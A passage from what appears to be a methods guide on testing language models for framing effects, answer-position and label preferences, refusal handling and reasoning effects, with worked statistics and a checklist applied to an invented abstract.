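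Coders can also refuse to classify some replies. The Anthropic coder declined to code 294, all about the two dilemmas involving a vet, and the OpenAI coder classed 291 of these as favoring the cost-benefit course. A researcher who used only the Anthropic coder would have lost replies that almost all favored that course.

The coded decisions tracked the ratings well. Huang calculated the correlation across dilemmas for each configuration, and the median was 0.87 (range 0.77 to 0.94). The correlation with balanced yes-or-no answers was also 0.87. This is good evidence that the formats mostly agree on which dilemmas draw more support for the cost-benefit course. It is weak evidence that they agree on the overall level of support, because a format that pushed every answer equally toward that course would leave the correlation unchanged.

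Free text does not remove every order effect. Huang never changed the stories, so a model that favored whichever course of action a story mentioned last would also do so in free text. Framing and decoy tests should describe the options in both orders even when the model answers in its own words.

In a framing test, the question's wording can also affect how the coder classifies replies, because replies often repeat phrases such as "save 200 people" or "let 400 die", and one kind may be easier to classify. The coder should use the same neutral category descriptions for both wordings, such as "certain outcome" and "gamble". The tester can then take replies with a known choice, rewrite each in the other wording, and see whether the coder classifies it differently.

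### What reasoning changed

Huang ran the same models with and without reasoning, which is cleaner than comparing different models. The table shows seven models with no reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting tested. As before, a flip score of 0 means coherent answers. The token counts are medians for these yes-or-no questions at the highest setting.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Flip score | Word part | Position part |
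|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 443 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 611 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 570 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 136 | 0.01 → −0.04 | 0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 226 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
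| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 |

Reasoning removed most of the artifact in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6 it nearly eliminated the position preference but left the preference for "no". GPT-5.4 mini had almost no lean without reasoning, but with reasoning it leaned toward "yes", more at the low setting (0.19) than at the high one. Luna's flip score hardly changed, but its preference for the affirmative verdict with lettered answers fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Testing only the yes-or-no format would have missed that improvement.

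Luna's median of zero tokens is not a mistake. A request for reasoning often produced none:

- Sonnet 5 at low effort did not reason in 99.1% of calls.
- Sonnet 4.6 at low effort did not reason in 96.5%.
- Luna at low effort did not reason in 60.5%.
- Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 8,000 tokens used a median of seven.

The amount of reasoning also depended on the answer format. At its high setting, Luna skipped reasoning in 62% of the yes-or-no calls, but in only 19% of the rating calls and 21% of the calls with lettered answers. Two formats compared at the same setting may therefore also differ in how much the model reasons. Researchers should record the reasoning tokens for each condition and describe the result by how much the model reasoned rather than by the name of the setting.

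A smaller average artifact may also mean only that the model has become more decisive. Huang's fitted values of *m* and *s* for Haiku imply these gaps between the two versions of a question:

| Haiku 4.5 | Clear stance (0.5) | Evenly balanced (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 36 points | 50 points |
| With reasoning | 8 points | 54 points |

Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of the answer word when Haiku already favored one course, but left it about the same when Haiku had no preference. The estimate with reasoning is imprecise because many choice rates were close to 0% or 100%. Still, the pattern suggests that reasoning may not remove the effect in framing tests, whose options are meant to be nearly equal.

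Results on exam questions are more favorable. When Li and colleagues prompted eight models to think step by step, the gap between the best and worst answer slots narrowed in six of them, to 2.7 points in Qwen3-235B, for example. But dilemmas, unlike exam questions, have no correct answer for reasoning to find. Reasoning can also change the bias under test, so a framing effect that disappears after reasoning may have been a real feature of the model's immediate answers.

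### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers to two moral dilemmas than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge.

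Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the newer reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. The original trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" without describing the dilemma, and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. With 1,000 replies per model and dilemma, the reasoning models again answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o.

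Himmelreich then tried three variations, with 100 replies per model to each prompt. One changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", one described the scenario in full, and one asked whether the action was "morally permissible" instead of whether the user should do it. The table gives the percentage of all replies that were "yes", the utilitarian answer.

| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
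|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low rate of "yes" answers to the trolley question occurs with one wording of the prompt and disappears when the prompt describes the scenario. Himmelreich attributes the low rate to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, but this explains only part of it. The prompt that described the scenario also asked for advice, and it got 100% "yes". On the original prompt, 14% of GPT-4o's replies were "yes", 17% were "no", and 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. Even if every refusal and unclear reply had been a "yes", the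 rate would have been 83%.

In all of the variations, "yes" also means taking the utilitarian action, whether pulling or pushing. When an additional check reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the trolley problem, GPT-4o mini still answered "yes", so its 100% is weak evidence of a utilitarian view. And calling an action permissible doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, since many people who reject that theory think pulling the lever is allowed.

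The evidence supports the original claim better in the footbridge dilemma. When the scenario was described, the two reasoning models answered "yes" in 71% and 43% of replies, and the other two models never did. But a comparison of four different models cannot establish that reasoning caused the gap.

Huang's ratings come closer to doing so, because they compare each model with itself. Between no reasoning and the highest reasoning setting, support for the cost-benefit course rose by 0.10 in GPT-5.5 and by 0.19 in both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only Luna's interval, from 0.11 to 0.27, lies well away from zero. Four Claude models showed no detectable shift, and their intervals exclude any rise above 0.08. Reasoning seems to make some OpenAI models somewhat more utilitarian on these dilemmas, but the evidence does not support the same claim about reasoning models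 in general.

Small differences between conditions are also doubtful because a model's answers can drift over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30% of replies on March 5, 2026, and in 14% on March 14. Alternating between conditions while collecting replies would guard against this.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Refusals can create a false effect if they remove different choices in different conditions. Suppose a model would choose the gamble in 50 of 100 replies under both wordings of the disease problem, but under the lives-lost wording it refuses to answer in half the cases where it would have chosen the sure program. That leaves 50 gambles and 25 sure choices, so the gamble's share of valid replies rises from 50% to 67%, a false framing effect of 17 points.

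Equal refusal rates don't rule out a false effect. If the lives-saved wording led the model to refuse in half of the cases where it would have gambled, both wordings would have 25 refusals. The gamble's share would be 33% under the lives-saved wording and 67% under the other, doubling the false effect.

Even the order of "yes" and "no" in a prompt can change the refusal rate. In the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini refused in 86% of replies to the original prompt, but in 52% when the prompt said "No or Yes". "Yes" stayed at 2% of replies, while "no" rose from 12% to 46%. An analyst who dropped the refusals would have seen "yes" fall from 14% to 4% of valid answers, which looks like a change in moral judgment.

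The reasoning setting can do the same. Without reasoning and at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of its 480 rating questions about the vet dilemmas, but it refused none with the 8,000-token budget.

Some replies are counted as missing only because the scoring program could not read them. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer in bold with a period inside the bold, a format that Huang's main rule did not accept. The program could read 78% of replies to questions that used "approve" and "yes or no", but only 44% of replies to questions that used "oppose" and "no or yes". A slightly looser rule recovered all but one of the 2,400 missing replies.

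Whether reasoning clearly moved Sonnet 4.6's flip score toward zero also depended on the scoring rule. Under the strict rule, the shift was 0.06 and the interval included zero. Under a looser rule that Huang added, the shift was 0.14 and the interval excluded zero. The position preference fell under both rules.

Length limits can cause answers to be lost in a way that looks random but is not. In one part of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 510 of Claude Opus 5's replies were cut off before the verdict. With the limit doubled, 509 of them produced a usable answer, and 319 of those changed the earlier verdict.

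A tester should therefore read a sample of the rejected replies from each condition, repair the scoring program, and rerun truncated replies before excluding anything. If some replies still can't be scored, the tester can calculate the smallest and largest possible effects, as in a framing test. In the sycophancy study, the main yes-or-no and letter effects kept the same direction at both bounds. For o3-mini's original footbridge replies, the same calculation gives a possible "yes" rate of 2% to 88%, a range too wide to show how utilitarian the model is.

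## Estimating position preferences and interpreting what remains

Scoring the replies gives a choice rate for each item in each wording and form. A logistic regression on these rates separately estimates the framing effect and the preferences for position and label.

### One equation for a framing test

Give every reply three codes:

- *W* is +½ for the lives-lost wording and −½ for the lives-saved wording
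- *P* is +½ when the gamble comes first and −½ when it comes second
- *L* is +½ when the gamble carries the label A and −½ when it carries B

The log-odds of choosing the gamble on item *i* are then

*aᵢ* + *fW* + *pP* + *lL* + *cWP* + *dWL*

The content term *aᵢ* is the gamble's appeal on item *i*, *f* is the framing effect, *p* is the preference for the first position, and *l* is the preference for the letter A. The equation's last two terms let the position and label preferences differ between the wordings, as GPT-4's did between "closer" and "farther" in Brucks and Toubia's experiment. For a decoy test, *W* records which option the decoy is meant to favor, and the outcome is whether the model chooses the target over the competitor.

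A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose the letters always run A, B, so that one term covers both position and label, and a model chooses the gamble at these rates (log-odds in brackets):

| Wording | Gamble first | Gamble second |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 60% (0.41) | 25% (−1.10) |
| Lives lost | 80% (1.39) | 40% (−0.41) |

- The framing effect is 0.98 with the gamble first and 0.69 with it second, an average of 0.84.
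- The order preference is 1.50 under the first wording and 1.79 under the second, an average of 1.65.
- The interaction is the difference between 1.79 and 1.50, or 0.29.

This model's order preference is about twice as large as its framing effect and changes only a little with the wording. (The pull *b* in earlier examples is half of *p*, because *p* measures the whole difference between the two orders.)

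The codes of one half matter because with codes of 0 and 1, the default in many statistics programs, *f* describes the framing effect only in the order coded 0. The same data would then give a framing effect of 0.69 or 0.98, depending on which order is coded 0.

Saturated cells are a problem here too, because the log-odds are infinite when every answer in a cell is the same. In one analysis, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the study of shopping agents, used Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps such estimates finite.

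The shopping study also shows why the content terms may need to vary between conditions. Without any marketing message, each extra percentage point of price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1. When the pricier product carried a strong claim about its popularity, the decrease was only 0.3. If an analysis used one price effect for both conditions, other terms would absorb the difference, which could then look like an interaction.

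An interaction that is not statistically significant may still be large. The study found no clear interaction between price and position for four messages, but it had only six product pairs. For the popularity claim, the interval for the interaction runs from about −0.08 to 0.22 per percentage point, so the interaction could be more than half as large as the price effect.

### Counting items instead of replies

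The size of a framing effect usually varies between items, and collecting more replies to the same items does not reduce that variation. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items, and choice rates are near one half.

| Items | Replies per item and wording | Standard error, replies treated as independent | Standard error, items treated as the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
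| 50 | 40 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 400 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 40 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |

Collecting ten times as many replies to the same items barely improves the estimate of how the model responds to items of this kind, whereas using ten times as many items cuts the error by two thirds.

A bootstrap over items gives the right kind of interval. The program draws 50 items at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each drawn item together. It then refits the equation. After drawing and refitting about 2,000 times, it reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

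The shopping study did this with its product pairs. Each condition had 1,152 trials but only six pairs, and the pairs differed widely. The popularity claim offset a price premium of 12.9% overall, but only 10.0% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another. According to the study, intervals based on six pairs may still be too narrow.

Repeated calls also miss variation caused by wording. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi asked models to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" raised one model's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Inserting four invisible characters after the question, without adding "only", raised it by the same amount.

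Mohammadi then added "only" to 1,024 versions of the question, which differed in wording and layout but offered the same flights. The model became more likely to choose the cheap flight in 347 versions, less likely in 429, and equally likely in 248. Collecting more replies to the original version would have confirmed the framing effect, even though it disappears or reverses in most of the others. A tester should therefore write several paraphrases of each item and report how much the effect varies between them.

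### What an average hides

These three invented models all choose the gamble 50% of the time over a balanced set of items.

| Model | Gamble first | Gamble second | Average | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% of items |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% of items |
| Firmly prefers the gamble on half the items and the sure program on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% of items |

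The average does not distinguish between these models. The rates for each order identify the first model, but only the item-by-item comparison distinguishes random choices from firm preferences.

A model like the first one can still produce results that look meaningful. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product in about 97% of the shopping trials, so its average choice rate stayed near 50% at almost any price. The standard calculation nevertheless gave it a price premium for every marketing message, from 0.7% for a neutral sentence to more than 26% for a popularity claim. The researchers excluded the model from their comparisons because these premiums mostly reflected noise around the 50% line.

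Agreement between orders can also mislead if it comes from saturation. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* tested Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on pairs of survey questions. It varied which question came first rather than the order of the options within a question. The QQ equality holds when the answers to two yes-or-no questions differ equally often in either order.

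In human surveys, the share of people who answer two questions differently stays nearly the same even when question order changes the answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57% did so after a question about Al Gore. Yet the share who gave the two politicians different ratings was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

The model satisfied the equality on five of 18 pairs, but 17 of the 18 were saturated, meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. On one pair that passed, both answers were "no" every time in one order. In the other order, both were "yes" 39% of the time and both "no" 61% of the time. The pair passed because the two answers always matched, even though changing the order changed each question's "yes" rate by 39 percentage points.

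Averaging over labels hid further differences. On another pair, the gap between the two disagreement rates was −0.56 with one assignment of the letters and +0.92 with the other, which average to +0.18. Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used letters.

A saturated model may appear unaffected by framing for the same reason. Researchers can test whether framing really has no effect by using items closer to a tie or a fit like Huang's.

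A report on a choice test should therefore include

- the choice rate in every form under each wording, and how many of these rates are above 99% or below 1%
- the effect in percentage points and in log-odds
- the position and label preferences, and how they change between wordings, with intervals
- the share of items on which the model makes the same choice in both orders
- refusals and unreadable replies for each wording
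- the number of items and paraphrases, and whether the intervals treat these or single replies as the sample
- the exact model version, dates, temperature and amount of reasoning

### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

A position preference does little harm if it only settles ties, but the user gets a worse choice if it makes a model reject the option it would otherwise prefer. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models compared résumés for four professions and paint colors for a child's room, each in four tiers of quality.

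The method compares answers at temperatures 0 and 1. At 0, the model gives its most probable answer, so a small position preference can decide every choice. At 1, its answers vary, so a weaker preference for one option can show up over many replies in both orders.

| Kind of preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half the time | Content outweighs position |
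| Fragile | Same position in both orders | One option wins more than half the time | Position outweighs content |
| Indifferent | Same position in both orders | An even split | Content favors neither |

Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with two options worth 5 and 5.1 to the model and a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. Without noise, whichever option comes first always wins, which hides the preference for the better one. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 62.5% of the time, so the preference becomes visible.

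In the color test, each of the three models judged one pair from each of the four tiers, for a total of 12 cases. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 cases. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a significant preference for one color, so position had been overriding those preferences at temperature 0.

The 12 out of 12 result is weak evidence of how often position decides choices in general, because the researchers had picked pairs in which neither color won consistently. The overridden preferences may also be mild. In one résumé comparison, the split between the preferred candidate and the other was 60 to 40. Each color pair had 100 replies at temperature 1, so a split had to reach about 61 to 39 to count as significant. Some of the four "indifferent" cases may therefore be fragile preferences that were too weak to detect.

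Position still had a much larger effect than gender, which the study also varied. When a man and a woman had comparable résumés, GPT-4o mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time but the candidate in its favored position 92.8% of the time. A hiring audit that always put the woman in that position would greatly overstate the model's preference for women.

### A preference that moves with quality

All three models tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different levels of quality. When the options were colors, GPT-4o mini favored the first option in the top two tiers, Claude 3 Haiku only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B in the top three.

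This shift could create a false framing effect. Suppose a model treats options described by lives saved as good and options described by deaths as poor. If the sure program comes first under both wordings, as in the original disease problem, the model will lean toward the sure program in the lives-saved version and toward the gamble in the deaths version. Position alone would then produce the human framing pattern. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but the interaction term *c* would detect it.

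With three options, the models again tended to favor the first when quality was high, but two of them sometimes favored the middle when quality was low. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini always chose the middle color in the second-lowest tier, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time in the lowest. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle color in the second-highest tier and split its choices evenly between the first and last. A single term for "first" cannot describe these patterns, so an analysis of three options needs separate terms for two of the three positions.

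Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with a standard learned in training and inflate the first option when it exceeds that standard. They acknowledge that this does not explain the preference for the middle.

### How close the options have to be

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino varied how uncertain the choice was. Five models chose between two answers to each of 7,609 questions in Italian. The easiest version included a passage containing the correct answer, the next omitted the passage, and the hardest offered two answers that were both irrelevant to the question. Answer order hardly mattered when the passage was included, but its influence grew sharply as the choice became more uncertain. In the hardest version, however, neither answer is better, so a position preference can only break ties.

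Buchanan and Foster, who had models choose between investments, likewise report that position mattered only when two investments were identical or nearly so, and conclude that it had no economic consequence. Their estimates make this less certain. Between identical investments, Qwen3 14B favored one position by more than 7 in log-odds, while an extra percentage point of expected return added only about 0.63. If the position preference stayed that strong between different investments, it would have the same effect as about 12 percentage points of return, in a test where returns ranged from 2% to 18%.

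Llama 3.1 8B had a much weaker position preference, about 0.33 in log-odds. But it also responded so weakly to returns that the preference would be worth about 8 points.

Buchanan and Foster believe the position preference shrinks when the investments differ. If they are right, one constant position term would fit the data poorly, and an analyst should estimate separate terms for near-ties and clear choices. If the preference does not shrink, position has economic consequences.

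Expressing a position preference in money makes its importance easier to judge. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o chose the first option 56.3% of the time, but that rate combines trials in which price or a marketing message decided the choice with trials in which little besides position distinguished the options. The price premium that offsets the advantage of coming first is more informative. But this premium is the position preference divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so a high premium can mean a strong position preference or low sensitivity to price.

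The premiums of 1.0% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet are approximate. GPT-4o almost always chose the first product when prices were equal and almost always chose the cheaper one when prices differed by 2%, the smallest difference reported. The 1.0% figure is a straight-line estimate between those two points, so the true value could be anywhere from just above zero to just under 2%.

Position also changed how large a price premium the marketing messages could offset. A recommendation by audio experts offset a premium of 25.7% when the recommended product came first and 13.1% when it came second. The balanced figure of 19.8% fairly summarizes the two orders but differs from the effect in each.

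### Is a position preference itself a cognitive bias?

*CogBias* reasonably counts a preference for the first option among its biases. Order is irrelevant to the merits of two programs or products, so a chooser swayed by it violates the same invariance norm that framing tests use. People are also swayed by order, and the consequences for a user are the same whatever the cause.

The benchmark's definitions fit this less well. It defines a cognitive bias as a departure from a correct answer that a program can compute, but it measures the first-option preference on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. It also groups this preference with biases it attributes to how developers train models, which does not imply that the cause is the same as in people. It describes position bias in models that act as judges as an artifact, distinct from cognitive biases.

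Its score for position independence, 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the rate of choosing the first option, has a separate fault. Because many questions have more than two options, a model that ignored position would choose the first 36.8% of the time and score 0.74, while a model that favored the first option enough to choose it half the time would score 1.

The stronger reason to keep position preferences separate from human order effects is that the two can differ in direction and in when they occur. In people, the favored end of a list depends on whether they read it or hear it, and psychologists have explained order effects partly by limits on memory. A model receives the whole list as text, yet gpt-5-mini's preference reversed when only the answer format changed. Yin and colleagues also know of no human counterpart to the shift with quality. Their similar claim about the preference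 for the middle is doubtful, since psychologists have found that people choosing among identical items often take one from the middle.

Training can also change a position preference without changing the preference under study. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk. For one version, training also penalized answers that changed when the options swapped places. Both versions reached the intended attitude to risk, but the one trained without the penalty chose the first option 57.3% of the time, while the one trained with it did so 49.9% of the time. A model's measured risk and position preferences can therefore have separate causes.

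Models are sometimes no more sensitive to position than people are. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of 13 models recommend songs based on the songs' titles and lyrics. Some populations saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the songs in random order. Others saw the same counts with the most popular songs at the top. The researchers compared the results with those of Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people chose songs to download.

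Seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations much further from their independent judgments than it moved people's. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the lists were in random order and about four times when they were sorted. Sorting raised the models' divergence by roughly 65%, so these ratios imply that it more than tripled people's. This suggests that people responded more strongly to list position, even though the models followed the crowd more.

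The comparison between humans and models is indirect. In the human experiment, the layout also changed from a grid to a list when the songs were sorted, and the models' prompt for the sorted condition stated that the order reflected popularity. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark because the songs and tasks differed.

A position preference is itself a bias, and testers should report it as a position preference. They can call it human-like only if people and models answer the same items in the same layouts and show the same direction of preference under the same conditions.

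### A checklist applied to an invented abstract

> We test whether language models share the human framing effect. Twelve models answered 20 medical scenarios, each worded once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of lives lost. We randomized option order and collected 100 replies to each prompt, for a total of 48,000. After we excluded refusals (9%), the models chose the risky treatment in 31% of replies to the lives-saved wording and 52% of replies to the lives-lost wording (p < 0.001). We conclude that language models are loss-averse and have inherited this bias from people.

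| Question | Answer for this abstract |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence match the claim? | The 21-point gap is a contrast, as a framing claim requires. Loss aversion is one possible explanation, which the study did not test. |
| Did every item appear in every order under both wordings? | Unclear. "Randomized" could mean a new order for each reply or one order for all 100. |
| Are there results for each order and label? | No, so a preference that changed with the wording could explain part of the gap. |
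| Are the choice rates saturated? | Unknown. A rate of 31% could mean a moderate rate on every scenario or near-certain gambles on about six of the 20. |
| What is the sample? | Twenty scenarios. The p-value probably treats 48,000 replies as independent. |
| Could refusals explain the result? | They could change its size but not its direction. |
| Did the models pass items with a clear best answer? | The abstract mentions none. |
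| Did people answer the same items? | No, and "inherited" would also need evidence about training. |

Assigning every refusal to one treatment or the other shows how much refusals could change the gap. The gap stays between about 9 and 30 points, regardless of how the 9% that were refusals are divided between the wordings.

Option order could have produced the result. Suppose each prompt had one random order, shared by all 100 replies and all 12 models. A model that always picked the first option would then choose the risky treatment in either 0% or 100% of its replies to each prompt. Chance alone would give it a gap of at least 21 points, in either direction, in about 15% of such studies. Averaging over the 12 models would not reduce this error if they all favored the first option, because the error would be the same for each model.

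The data would support a narrower conclusion if the authors drew a new option order for each reply and the gap holds within each order and in a bootstrap over scenarios. The conclusion would be that, on these 20 medical scenarios, the 12 models chose the risky treatment more often when the wording described deaths.
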